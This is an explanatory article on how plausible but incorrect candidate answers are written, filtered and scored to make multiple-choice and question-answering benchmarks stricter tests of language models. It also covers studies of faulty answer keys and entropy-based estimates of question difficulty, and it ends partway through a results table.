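# Using plausible but incorrect candidate answers to test the robustness of question-answering models

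## What a plausible wrong answer is and why it makes a stricter test

Researchers use question answering to measure what a language model knows, usually by reporting the share of questions it gets right on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with recorded answers. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the questions. A plausible wrong answer is an incorrect answer that a reader or model could mistake for the correct one if they know or check too little. Offering a model such an answer tests whether it still answers correctly when given a convincing alternative.

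If the question "What is the capital of the USA?" comes with the options Washington, D.C., "bicycle", "Tuesday" and "soup", a model can answer correctly using only the fact that a capital is a city. That fact no longer helps if the wrong options are Memphis, Tulsa and Boise, but the model can still answer correctly by choosing the most famous name. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) gives a similar example, in which Paris stands out from Tallinn and Antananarivo because it is a much more prevalent concept. If the wrong options are New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore, choosing the most famous name can lead to the wrong city, because New York is at least as famous as Washington. A vague association with the federal government isn't enough either, because New York and Philadelphia both served as the capital in the eighteenth century. Choosing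 reliably among these options requires knowing which city is the capital today.

*Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same question to introduce PlausibleQA, a dataset of wrong answers scored by how convincing they are. New York and Memphis are both incorrect, but New York is the more prominent city, so a scoring system might give New York 0.95 and Memphis 0.15.

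An experiment by Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, suggests how much the wrong options matter. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and replaced every wrong option with the name of an unrelated city, such as Paris, Seoul or Tokyo. Three small open models from 2024 answered both versions. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, from 91.4% to 99.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 73.3% to 98.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a described scene. Leading models now score close to the maximum on several established benchmarks with the original options, so the same replacement could raise their scores only slightly.

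The small models still got thirty questions wrong. One asked where people would go to try blowfish. The correct option was a fish market, but Tokyo, intended as a wrong option, was also reasonable because blowfish is a Japanese delicacy. Another asked which option is not part of an atom, which made Paris a correct answer even though it was intended as a wrong one. Song and Park attributed 21 of the thirty failures to these two kinds of accident. Whether an answer is plausible depends on the question, so a test writer cannot assume that a harmless wrong answer to one question will be harmless in another.

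### Terms

In a multiple-choice question, the correct option is called the key and each wrong option is called a distractor. A distractor can be implausible, as "soup" was. Mozafari and colleagues use "candidate answer" to mean only a plausible wrong answer, although in everyday use the phrase would also include the correct one.

Plausibility is how likely an answer appears to be correct, whether or not it is, and it depends on who is judging. If the question asks for the capital of the United States, New York is plausible to someone who assumes that a country's largest city is its capital, but not to someone who has lived in Washington. A plausibility score measures this for a particular group of people or a particular model, and it may not hold for another.

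Mozafari and colleagues describe robustness, in its general usage, as the ability to stay accurate when someone rewords the question or adds misleading material. The tests here concern one part of that ability, which is how far a model keeps giving the correct answer when it meets a plausible wrong one. Robustness differs from knowledge. If a model asked for the capital of the United States answers "Washington" without options but then picks New York from a list, it has failed on robustness, because it could already give the correct answer. A model that answers "New York" without options does not know the capital, and seeing it pick New York from a list adds little to what that first answer showed.

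### Four forms of question answering

Plausible wrong answers play a different role in each common form of question answering. In span extraction, used in the 2016 benchmark SQuAD, the model receives a passage and picks out the span of words that answers the question. The wrong answers are other spans in the passage. For example, a passage on the history of the American capital would contain several city names. In free answering, the model receives only the question and writes its own answer, which a person or a program compares with a reference answer. In multiple choice, it receives the question and a list of options. In a fourth form, it receives the question with one proposed answer and judges whether that answer is correct.

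*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes free answers from multiple choice. Let Q be a question and A the set of all its correct answers, including paraphrases. A free answer R is right if it belongs to A. In multiple choice, the model receives Q, a key a from A, and distractors w1 to wn from outside A, and it scores only by returning a. It therefore only has to distinguish a from those particular distractors, which may be much easier than generating a member of A. Judging the options one at a time is stricter, because the model must accept a and reject every distractor without comparing them.

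Chandak and colleagues compared these forms on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy was about 52% when it answered freely, about 50% when it judged answers one at a time, and significantly higher on ordinary multiple choice. They also checked, question by question, whether each form agreed with a rule-based check of the model's free answers. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.43 for one-at-a-time judging. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model got credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

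Many questions depend on their options, so dropping the options altogether is not a general remedy. "Which of these best describes..." cannot be answered without a list. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions in two well-known benchmarks that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single answer, they discarded more than half. Multiple choice therefore remains in wide use, and much of its value depends on the distractors.

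### What a correct choice is evidence of

A correct choice shows that the model could tell the correct answer from the listed alternatives. If the question asks for a capital and the alternatives are "bicycle", "Tuesday" and "soup", this takes little more than recognizing what sort of thing a capital is.

A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If it can discard one wrong option as absurd, it is right 33% of the time. Discarding two raises this to 50%, and discarding all three raises it to 100%.

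The same figures show how strongly a correct choice suggests that a model knows the answer. Suppose a model that knows the answer always chooses it, and a model that doesn't know guesses evenly among the m options it cannot rule out. A correct choice is then m times as likely from the first model as from the second, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by m. The last column below assumes even odds before the choice.

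| Options the model cannot rule out | Chance of a lucky correct choice | Probability that the model knows the answer, after a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row the correct choice has taught the tester nothing. The probability was 50% before the question and it is 50% after.

Implausible distractors can make a test overstate how much a model knows. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 40 answers and can rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60 questions will score about 70. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model has a 25% chance of getting a question right when it doesn't know the answer. The corrected score is therefore (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%, although the model knows only 40% of the answers. If all the distractors had been plausible enough that the model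 couldn't rule them out, it would have scored about 55, and the correction would have given the true figure of 40%.

All this assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to choose any of the remaining options, but a good distractor attracts such models. A model that mistakes the largest city for the capital will choose New York every time and score zero on that question, where blind guessing would average 25%. If the distractors are so attractive that only one in ten models without the answer chooses correctly, a correct choice multiplies the odds that a model knows the answer by ten, whereas four equally attractive options would multiply them by four. The value of a correct choice as evidence therefore depends largely on the most attractive wrong answer. Weak options add little, since a model can rule them out and choose among the rest.

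Adding more options does not make up for implausible ones. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, raised the number of options from four to ten, with a language model writing the additional distractors. This reduced the chance of a random guess being right from 25% to 10%. But *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to check benchmark questions against a rubric from education research, found that the rate of implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators on writing flaws, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Implausible distractors were also among the five most common writing flaws across the 12 benchmarks audited.

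### The origin in educational testing

Teachers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. Three years later the US Army used the format to assess recruits on a large scale, and automatic scoring later helped it spread to schools and college admissions. As Zotos and colleagues note, students cross out the absurd options first and choose among the rest. Some examiners score this process by having students strike out wrong options until they are unsure which to remove next, which lets the examiner see partial knowledge directly.

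Test writers also use counts of how many students chose each option to find distractors that too few students choose. The usual guideline is that a distractor should attract at least about 5% of examinees. Song and Park trace it to Haladyna and Downing's *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (1993) and to a 2017 review of research on distractors by Mark Gierl and colleagues. A distractor below that level counts as non-functioning, and the writer should replace or remove it. Very easy questions are an exception, because when more than 90% of examinees choose the correct answer, too few remain for three distractors to get 5% each.

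Most exams do poorly by this standard. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, report that Haladyna and Downing examined 477 questions from four tests and found that over 38% of the distractors had each attracted fewer than 5% of students. Tarrant and colleagues then studied 514 four-option questions from seven nursing exams in Hong Kong. They also required a distractor to appeal more to weak students than to strong ones, which they checked by comparing the top and bottom 27% of the class. Only 13.8% of the questions had three distractors that met both conditions, 12.3% had none, and the rest had one or two. Students never chose 10.2% of the distractors.

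Questions with more working distractors were also harder on most of the exams. On one exam, students got 94% of answers right when no distractor worked and 60% when all three did. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because students make few wrong choices on an easy question, so fewer of its distractors can count as working. The figures therefore don't prove that better distractors made the questions harder. Song and Park's experiment with city names is a better test of this because they changed the distractors and kept the questions the same.

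The 5% threshold is a convention, and the share of distractors that fail depends a good deal on where it is set. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* covers 2,948 distractors from exams held between 2005 and 2007. Of these, 68.3% were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, but only 31.5% fail if the threshold is 1%. Examiners still use the stricter 5% threshold, and *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, a 2026 study of a medical specialty exam, applies it to questions written with the help of AI.

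The guideline needs adapting for language models. It requires a large group of examinees who have taken the same test, and a distractor that misleads student nurses may have no effect on a model that has read the textbook, or the reverse. The principle that a wrong answer measures nothing if it tempts nobody still applies.

### Where a test can put the wrong answer

A tester can present a plausible wrong answer in four ways. Suppose the question is what the capital of the USA is, and the wrong answer is New York. New York can appear in a list of options with Washington, so that the model has to choose between them. The tester can also ask whether New York is the capital, so that the model has to reject it without being shown an alternative. A third way is to have the model read an encyclopedia passage that names New York as the capital before it answers. Finally, the tester can attribute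 the answer to a source, for instance by telling the model that a professor of American history gave it, to test whether the model still answers Washington when an authority contradicts it.

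## How plausible wrong answers are made and checked

A useful candidate answer must look correct but be wrong. People can write such answers from experience, a program can take them from a list or the passage, and a language model can compose them. These methods are generally better at making an answer look correct than at ensuring it is wrong, so test makers need to check that separately.

### Writing, swapping and extracting

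An expert writing distractors starts from the question and its correct answer, works out what mistake someone with a partial understanding would make, and writes down the answer that mistake leads to. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the formula H2O. Hydrogen and oxygen are good distractors because a student may recognize the two symbols without knowing what they form together. A trained generator might offer carbon, nitrogen and helium, which belong to the right subject but don't result from any misunderstanding of H2O.

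Experts' time is expensive, and the exam studies show that almost no test-takers choose many of the distractors experts write. Some datasets use cheaper writers. Zotos and colleagues note that the crowd workers who wrote SciQ, a set of science questions, were generally not experts and could choose from distractors that a small model suggested. Human writers' habits of length and wording can also reveal the correct answer, a problem covered in a later section.

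Swapping is easier to automate. A program takes the key, identifies its type, and replaces it with something else of that type, such as Philadelphia for Washington or 1789 for 1800. The replacement fits the question grammatically but may still be implausible, as the Boise example showed. Swapping can also produce a second correct answer, as when the question asks for a country that borders France and the program replaces Spain with Italy.

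Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate kind of swapping in *Programming with Data*. They extract concepts, relations between concepts, and chains of reasoning from textbook material in 16 disciplines, then make distractors by substituting a closely related concept, inverting a relation, or cutting a chain of reasoning short. Inverting a relation might turn a cause into an effect, while a shortened chain gives an answer that someone would reach by stopping too early. Inversion fails when a relation holds in both directions, because the inverted statement is also true.

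For questions about a passage, a program can extract wrong answers from the passage itself. Given the question and the correct answer, it looks for other names, dates or phrases that could take the correct answer's place. AdvRACE, a reading test covered later, includes extracted distractors. These are on topic, so a model that only matches words between question and passage may choose them. But the passage may also support the extracted answer, or it may use two names for the same thing, so that the "wrong" answer means the same as the correct one.

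### Prompting a language model

The quickest method today is to give a language model the question and the correct answer and ask for distractors. Zotos and colleagues did this with a short prompt that stated how many distractors they wanted and told the model not to include the correct answer. They reran the prompt in the roughly 0.5% of cases where the model returned the wrong number of distractors, repeated itself or included the correct answer. Language models also wrote the candidate answers in PlausibleQA.

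Including examples in the prompt brings a model's distractors closer to those people write. Alhazmi and colleagues automatically retrieved the five most similar questions from a training set and gave them to GPT-3.5 with their original distractors. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first distractor the model wrote matched one of the originals for 12.5% of questions with no examples, 17.4% with five random examples, and 20.9% with five similar ones.

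A question can have many good distractors, so a low match rate doesn't mean the model's distractors are bad. In a small trial with 30 questions, human raters scored the difficulty of distractors written from similar examples at 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the originals. The score fell to 3.15 when the model also wrote out its reasoning.

Different language models tend to produce the same distractors. Zotos and colleagues tested five models (Qwen 3 in three sizes, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS) on four sets of questions and counted how often two sources had written identical distractors. The models' distractors resembled one another and generally differed from those that people had written. The Qwen models were the most alike, and they probably learned from the same data. Overlap was highest on SciQ, perhaps because its questions allow fewer reasonable distractors. The count misses paraphrases,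 so the overlap in ideas could be larger, including the overlap with people.

A tester who wants to cover many kinds of mistake may therefore gain little from a second model's distractors and more from a teacher's. Models also make similar mistakes when answering questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines three models' answers to MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced the figure to 26–27%.

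### Training a generator: D-GEN

A developer can train a model specifically to write distractors, using existing questions with their original options as examples, instead of prompting a general model. Earlier generators of this kind often repeated the correct answer as a distractor. When Alhazmi and colleagues trained T5, a small language model from 2019, it did this at rates of 13% to 29% across six datasets. With prompted GPT-3.5, the rate stayed below 1%.

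Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained two much larger generators from Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU's auxiliary training set, about 99,800 multiple-choice questions from older collections such as school science tests and English reading exams. Given a question and its correct answer, each model learned to produce the original list of distractors. When a generator writes distractors for a new question, a program checks that there are three, that they all differ, and that none overlaps with the correct answer. If the list fails, the generator tries again.

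To test whether the generated distractors could stand in for the originals, Byun and Choi replaced all the distractors in MMLU with ones from the 70-billion-parameter version. They kept the distribution of correct answers over positions A to D the same, so that a model's tendency to favor certain positions would not distort the comparison. They then tested 21 open models on both versions of MMLU, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five, which gave 42 results to rank for each.

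The new distractors barely changed the ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.99. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, was 0.94. The 42 results form 861 pairs, so roughly 25 pairs changed order. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower on average with the new distractors, and the largest drop was about nine points.

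This agreement is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the models' scores ranged from chance level to about 80%, and almost any reasonable set of distractors would separate models that different. The choice of distractors could matter more among closely matched models. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-27B scored 75.1% on the original MMLU and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3%. With D-GEN's distractors, Gemma fell to 65.9% and Qwen only to 68.2%. Byun and Choi attribute some of the changes in rank to statistical uncertainty. Gemma's original lead was small enough for that explanation, but its deficit with D-GEN's distractors is about four times the standard error.

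Byun and Choi's second comparison uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. If the model gives the four options probabilities p1 to p4, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when the model is certain of one option, 1 when it is split evenly between two, and 2 when all four are equally likely. Distractors that are easy to dismiss should give low entropy. They measured entropy for three larger models in four subject areas and found a statistically significant difference between original and generated distractors in only one of the twelve comparisons. The generated distractors gave slightly higher entropy in eleven of the twelve, which fits the drop in accuracy.

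Neither comparison shows that the new distractors are incorrect answers. An option that is also correct would lower accuracy and raise entropy just as a good distractor does, and the automatic check detects only repetition and overlap. Some of the five-point drop could therefore come from questions with more than one correct answer.

Byun and Choi had people rate incorrectness from 1 to 5 in a separate trial on 700 items from seven kinds of task. D-GEN's distractors averaged 5.00 for mathematics, where a different number is wrong, but 3.76 for commonsense reasoning. In one commonsense item, a student had forgotten to do her assignment, and the task was to identify a plausible effect. The recorded answer was that she made up an excuse. D-GEN's distractors included "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are both at least as plausible.

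Training made the distractors more tempting. D-GEN scored 4.42 for distracting ability on reading comprehension, while the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model without the extra training scored 3.33. But because D-GEN was trained to write false statements, it sometimes wrote them even when the correct answer was "all of these", which requires the other options to be true.

### Adversarial filtering

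A generator's output usually contains many weak distractors and a few strong ones. Adversarial filtering finds the strong ones automatically by using a second model to discard any distractor it can recognize as wrong. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method for questions in which the model reads the start of a video caption and chooses what happens next. The correct answer is the caption's real continuation.

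1. For each caption, have a language model write a large number of endings, and pick a few of them as the current distractors.
2. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. Run the classifier on the test part. A distractor counts as easy if the classifier gives it a lower score than the real ending.
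5. Replace some of the easy distractors with unused endings that receive higher scores.
6. Return to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Because the data is split anew in each round, every question is eventually tested by a classifier that has not trained on it. For SWAG, the language model wrote 1,023 endings per caption, and the procedure reduced these to nine, replacing two easy ones per question in each round. The classifier combined four simple models that used features of style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the ending was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the remaining endings. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best systems of the time scored below 60%.

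This procedure selects endings that one classifier cannot tell from real ones, which doesn't guarantee that they are plausible. Google's language model BERT, released later in 2018, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. It still scored about 75% without the captions, so the endings must have differed in style from real ones in ways that the four simple models had not detected.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. When they used endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few of the endings were convincing. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy dropped below 30%. The filtering therefore needs both a good generator and a good classifier.

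The length of the endings also affected how well filtering worked. For articles from the how-to site WikiHow, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a mistake that a classifier can detect, but they also make mistakes easier for people to see. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences.

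On the finished HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. Systems that had played no part in the filtering also did badly. One scored 59% on SWAG but 33% on HellaSwag, so the selected endings were difficult for other models as well as BERT. Leading models have since nearly matched human scores.

### Harder distractors are more likely to be correct

Before human checking, BERT's accuracy on the HellaSwag questions built from video captions had fallen to 25.5%, but people agreed with the answer key only 60% of the time. The endings were short, averaging 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many were reasonable continuations. Over several rounds, Zellers and colleagues had workers rate the endings and replaced the wrong endings that seemed realistic. Human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, to about 52% on this part of the finished dataset, so some of the original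 difficulty had come from reasonable endings that were marked wrong.

The filtering rule makes it likely that some endings labeled wrong are actually good ones. An ending can score highly because it imitates a real ending well or because it is a good ending, and the classifier does not distinguish between the two. In SWAG, workers had judged a third of the generated endings they saw to be likely.

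Any method that searches for the most convincing wrong answers can also select correct answers by mistake. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 distractors, 50 of which are actually correct. A filter that keeps the most convincing ones might retain 40 of those 50 but only 95 of the 950 wrong answers, which would raise the share of correct answers from 5% to about 30%.

For example, suppose the question is which river is the longest in the world, and the answer key gives the Nile. The Danube is clearly wrong, but it isn't a tempting distractor. The Amazon is far more tempting, but some measurements make it longer than the Nile. A model that chooses the Amazon may have made a mistake, or its answer may be based on one of those measurements.

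### Second correct answers, ambiguous questions and wrong keys

A recorded failure counts against a model only if the model's answer is actually wrong. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the recorded answer is "4". Multiple-choice questions can also have a second correct option, as in the item about the forgotten assignment. The longest-river question is ambiguous because its answer depends on where the measurement starts and ends. An incorrect key penalizes models that know the answer and rewards those that make the same mistake as the test writer.

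Errors in benchmark questions and their answer keys are common enough to matter. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, based on part of the benchmark that experts rechecked by hand and released as MMLU-Redux. Some questions have an answer that was copied incorrectly, for example where the original source gives B and MMLU records C. Others lack the context needed to answer them.

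Now that models answer most of these questions correctly, their agreement can help find errors in the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was correct in 61. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option and the other had a correct option that none of the models chose.

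One of the 69 questions asked how buying an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because GDP counts domestic production. The purchase adds to consumption and reduces net exports by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change.

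MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so the method found 29 new ones. It missed the other 51 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in these questions. All twelve models must oppose a key for the method to detect it, so a single model that agrees with a wrong key is enough to hide the error. Together, the two efforts found 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, there were 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and for most of these the key gave the only correct answer.

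Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are less capable or the questions are harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which concerns medical questions, all eight responses agreed on 55–59% of questions in three benchmarks. The key marked 13–22% of these unanimous answers wrong, compared with 79% on a fourth benchmark written to be difficult for experts. Some of those keys may be faulty, but models that learned from similar text can also share a misconception. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) therefore treats agreement against a key only as a reason to review the question. A manual check of three suspicious items in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, found independent evidence that one had a wrong key. Another was ambiguous, and the third had the same distractor twice.

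Other automatic signals also miss many faulty questions. Song and Park tried to detect faulty questions from how models spread probability over the answer options. Among 373 questions that MMLU-Redux also covered, experts had marked nine as faulty, and each signal found between two and four of them. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked 100 mathematics questions that MMLU-Redux had covered and disagreed with it on one, where an expert had changed a correct answer key to a wrong one.

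A more careful audit gives the reviewer less chance to be swayed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered. It chose its own answer first, then judged whether the answer key was correct, wrong, outdated, ambiguous or only one of several defensible answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 objections, 125 stood. On 94 of the 612 questions, all twelve tested models had missed the keyed answer and at least eight had chosen the same other answer. Objections stood for 59 of these, so the audit gave no reason to blame the key for the other 35. The first reviewer was itself a language model, so it may share some of the tested models' misconceptions.

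Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. The faulty questions had little effect on the comparison between models, but such questions can badly distort a study of individual failures. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a model gives the true answer to all of those questions. Wrong keys then account for a tenth of the model's recorded failures if its recorded score is 80%, and for half of them if its score is 96%.

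## How plausibility is scored

A tester can measure how convincing a distractor is by asking people or a language model to judge it, or by counting how often test-takers choose it. Judgments can be collected before anyone takes the test, and a language model can supply many of them cheaply. Counts require test-takers, but they measure actual mistakes rather than predicted ones.

### Building PlausibleQA

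PlausibleQA has 10,000 questions with ten candidate answers each, and every candidate has several plausibility scores. Mozafari and colleagues started with 16,995 test questions from three existing collections, TriviaQA (from trivia websites), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and WebQuestions. A classifier sorted the questions by the kind of answer they needed, such as a person or a place. After dropping questions that called for a description, they sampled 10,000 of the remaining 15,812, keeping the same mix of types.

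LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then received each question with its correct answer and had to list ten other answers, each with a plausibility score from 0 to 100 and a reason for the score. The model had to leave the correct answer off the list because otherwise it scored that answer near 100 and the rest much lower.

A program accepted a list only if it contained ten different answers with scores in the right range. To catch duplicates that were worded differently, the program used a matching model based on BERT and counted answers as the same if they were more than 85% similar. If a list failed, LLaMA wrote a new one at a slightly higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied.

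These checks do not show that a candidate is wrong. As with adversarial filtering, any candidates that are also correct answers are most likely to be among the highest-scoring ones, which a tester would pick for a hard test.

Scores that a model writes in a list are also rather coarse. LLaMA often used multiples of five, so candidates could easily tie. Mozafari and colleagues therefore also had LLaMA compare the candidates two at a time and choose the one more likely to be correct, telling it to assume that it did not know the true answer. Each question's ten candidates form 90 ordered pairs, counting New York against Memphis and Memphis against New York separately, and the whole dataset has 900,000. LLaMA judged each ordered pair three times and the majority decided, so this method takes 270 prompts per question, compared with one for a list.

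### Turning comparisons into scores

The comparisons produce wins and losses, and a statistical model converts these into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each candidate a positive strength s. The probability that candidate a beats candidate b is then

P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b)

Suppose a judge compares each pair of New York, Philadelphia and Memphis 15 times as answers to the question about the American capital. New York beats Philadelphia 10 times and Memphis 12 times, and Philadelphia beats Memphis 10 times. Strengths of 4 for New York, 2 for Philadelphia and 1 for Memphis fit these results exactly. New York should beat Philadelphia with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 10 times in 15, and Memphis with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 12 times in 15. Philadelphia should beat Memphis with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 10 times in 15.

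Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would work equally well. Dividing each strength by the total gives scores of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Real results seldom fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. When every pair of candidates is compared equally often, as in PlausibleQA, counting wins would produce the same ranking, but the Bradley-Terry model also estimates how far apart the candidates are.

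The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more candidates by treating a ranking as a series of choices. With the same strengths, the probability that New York comes first is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), and the probability that Philadelphia then ranks ahead of Memphis is 2/(2 + 1). The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the two, about 0.38. With only two candidates, the formula is identical to Bradley-Terry, so the two models should give the same strengths when all the data are pairwise. Mozafari and colleagues got slightly different results from them, probably because the programs fitted the models differently.

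Spearman's correlation between the pairwise scores and the ones LLaMA had written in its lists was 0.62 for both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce. It was 0.65 for the version used in the experiments, a Plackett-Luce fit that took the list scores as its starting values. This higher correlation is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because a fit that starts from the list scores may stay closer to them. LLaMA also produced both kinds of score, so the correlation measures the consistency of LLaMA's own judgments, which is only moderate. The list scores average 31 and the pairwise scores 48, so a cutoff for "highly plausible" can select different candidates depending on which scores a tester uses.

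Fitting gives no finite strength for a candidate that wins every comparison. If New York had beaten both other cities all 30 times, raising its strength would always make the results slightly more probable. A program can avoid this by using a prior, an assumption about how far apart strengths usually are, but the prior then largely determines the gap between New York and the other cities.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write from the viewpoint of people between 1831 and 1930. For the more open-ended questions, a judge model compares every pair of reference answers, which include genuine passages from the period and distractors. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results gives each answer a strength, and further comparisons place the tested model's answer on the same scale. The genuine passages often beat every distractor, so *Chronologic*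 treats the strengths mainly as a ranking and uses a second model to convert them into scores. PlausibleQA has only two decisions for each pair of candidates, one in each order, so some candidates are likely to win every comparison there too, which makes the order of its scores more trustworthy than the distances between them.

### Agreement with people

Mozafari and colleagues tested whether LLaMA's comparisons matched human judgment, using five pairs of candidate answers from each of 100 questions. Six people aged 18 to 45, with education ranging from high school to a PhD, judged the pairs, with three people assigned to each. The majority agreed with LLaMA on 79.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

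Mozafari and colleagues used Wikipedia to label items by difficulty, and agreement was 87.06% on easy items and 69.09% on hard ones. The scores are therefore least reliable on difficult material, where a tester may most want good distractors. Part of the decline may be unavoidable, because people would also disagree with each other on some hard items. For example, if a question is about an obscure battle and both candidates are obscure generals, people may have little reason to prefer one.

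The raters also saw the correct answer and had instructions to look up anything unfamiliar before deciding. Someone who has just read about both generals can't easily judge which would fool a person who hasn't. The 79.2% therefore measures agreement with informed people about what looks plausible, which may differ from what misleads uninformed people.

Mozafari and colleagues use the scores to build hard and easy options and to weight the QARA score, both of which later sections cover.

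### Estimating a question's difficulty from its wrong answers

Plausibility scores can also help predict how hard a question is. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) proposes a method called Q-DAPS, which treats a question as hard if many wrong answers seem about equally plausible, and as easy if only a few stand out.

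LLaMA-3.3-70B first lists up to 20 candidates with scores, much as it did for PlausibleQA. Dividing each score by the total gives proportions p1 to pN, and the difficulty is their entropy divided by its largest possible value:

difficulty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N

If four candidates have scores of 80, 10, 5 and 5, their proportions are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. These contribute 0.258, 0.332, 0.216 and 0.216 to the entropy, which totals 1.022. The maximum entropy for four candidates is log₂ 4 = 2, so the difficulty is 1.022 / 2, or about 0.51. Four equal scores give a difficulty of 1.

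The formula gives a difficulty of 1 to both four scores of 80 and four scores of 5, even though none of the wrong answers is tempting in the second case. It gives a low difficulty to a question with one wrong answer that is far more plausible than the others, even though such an answer can mislead every model that lacks the correct one, as New York did in an earlier example. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

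Mozafari and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MuSiQue (whose questions require several facts in sequence) and QASC (which covers elementary science). Ten models, most from 2024, answered the questions without answer options. For each dataset, the researchers split the questions at the median difficulty score and compared the models' accuracy on the two halves. They reported the gap as Cohen's d, which here is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between models. A higher value means the method separates easy questions from hard ones more clearly, and a negative value means the models did better on the supposedly hard half.

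| Method | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-DAPS | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Q-DAPS without the popularity correction | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Q-DAPS without the correct answer | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average plausibility instead of entropy | −0.22 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Best result from any other method | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
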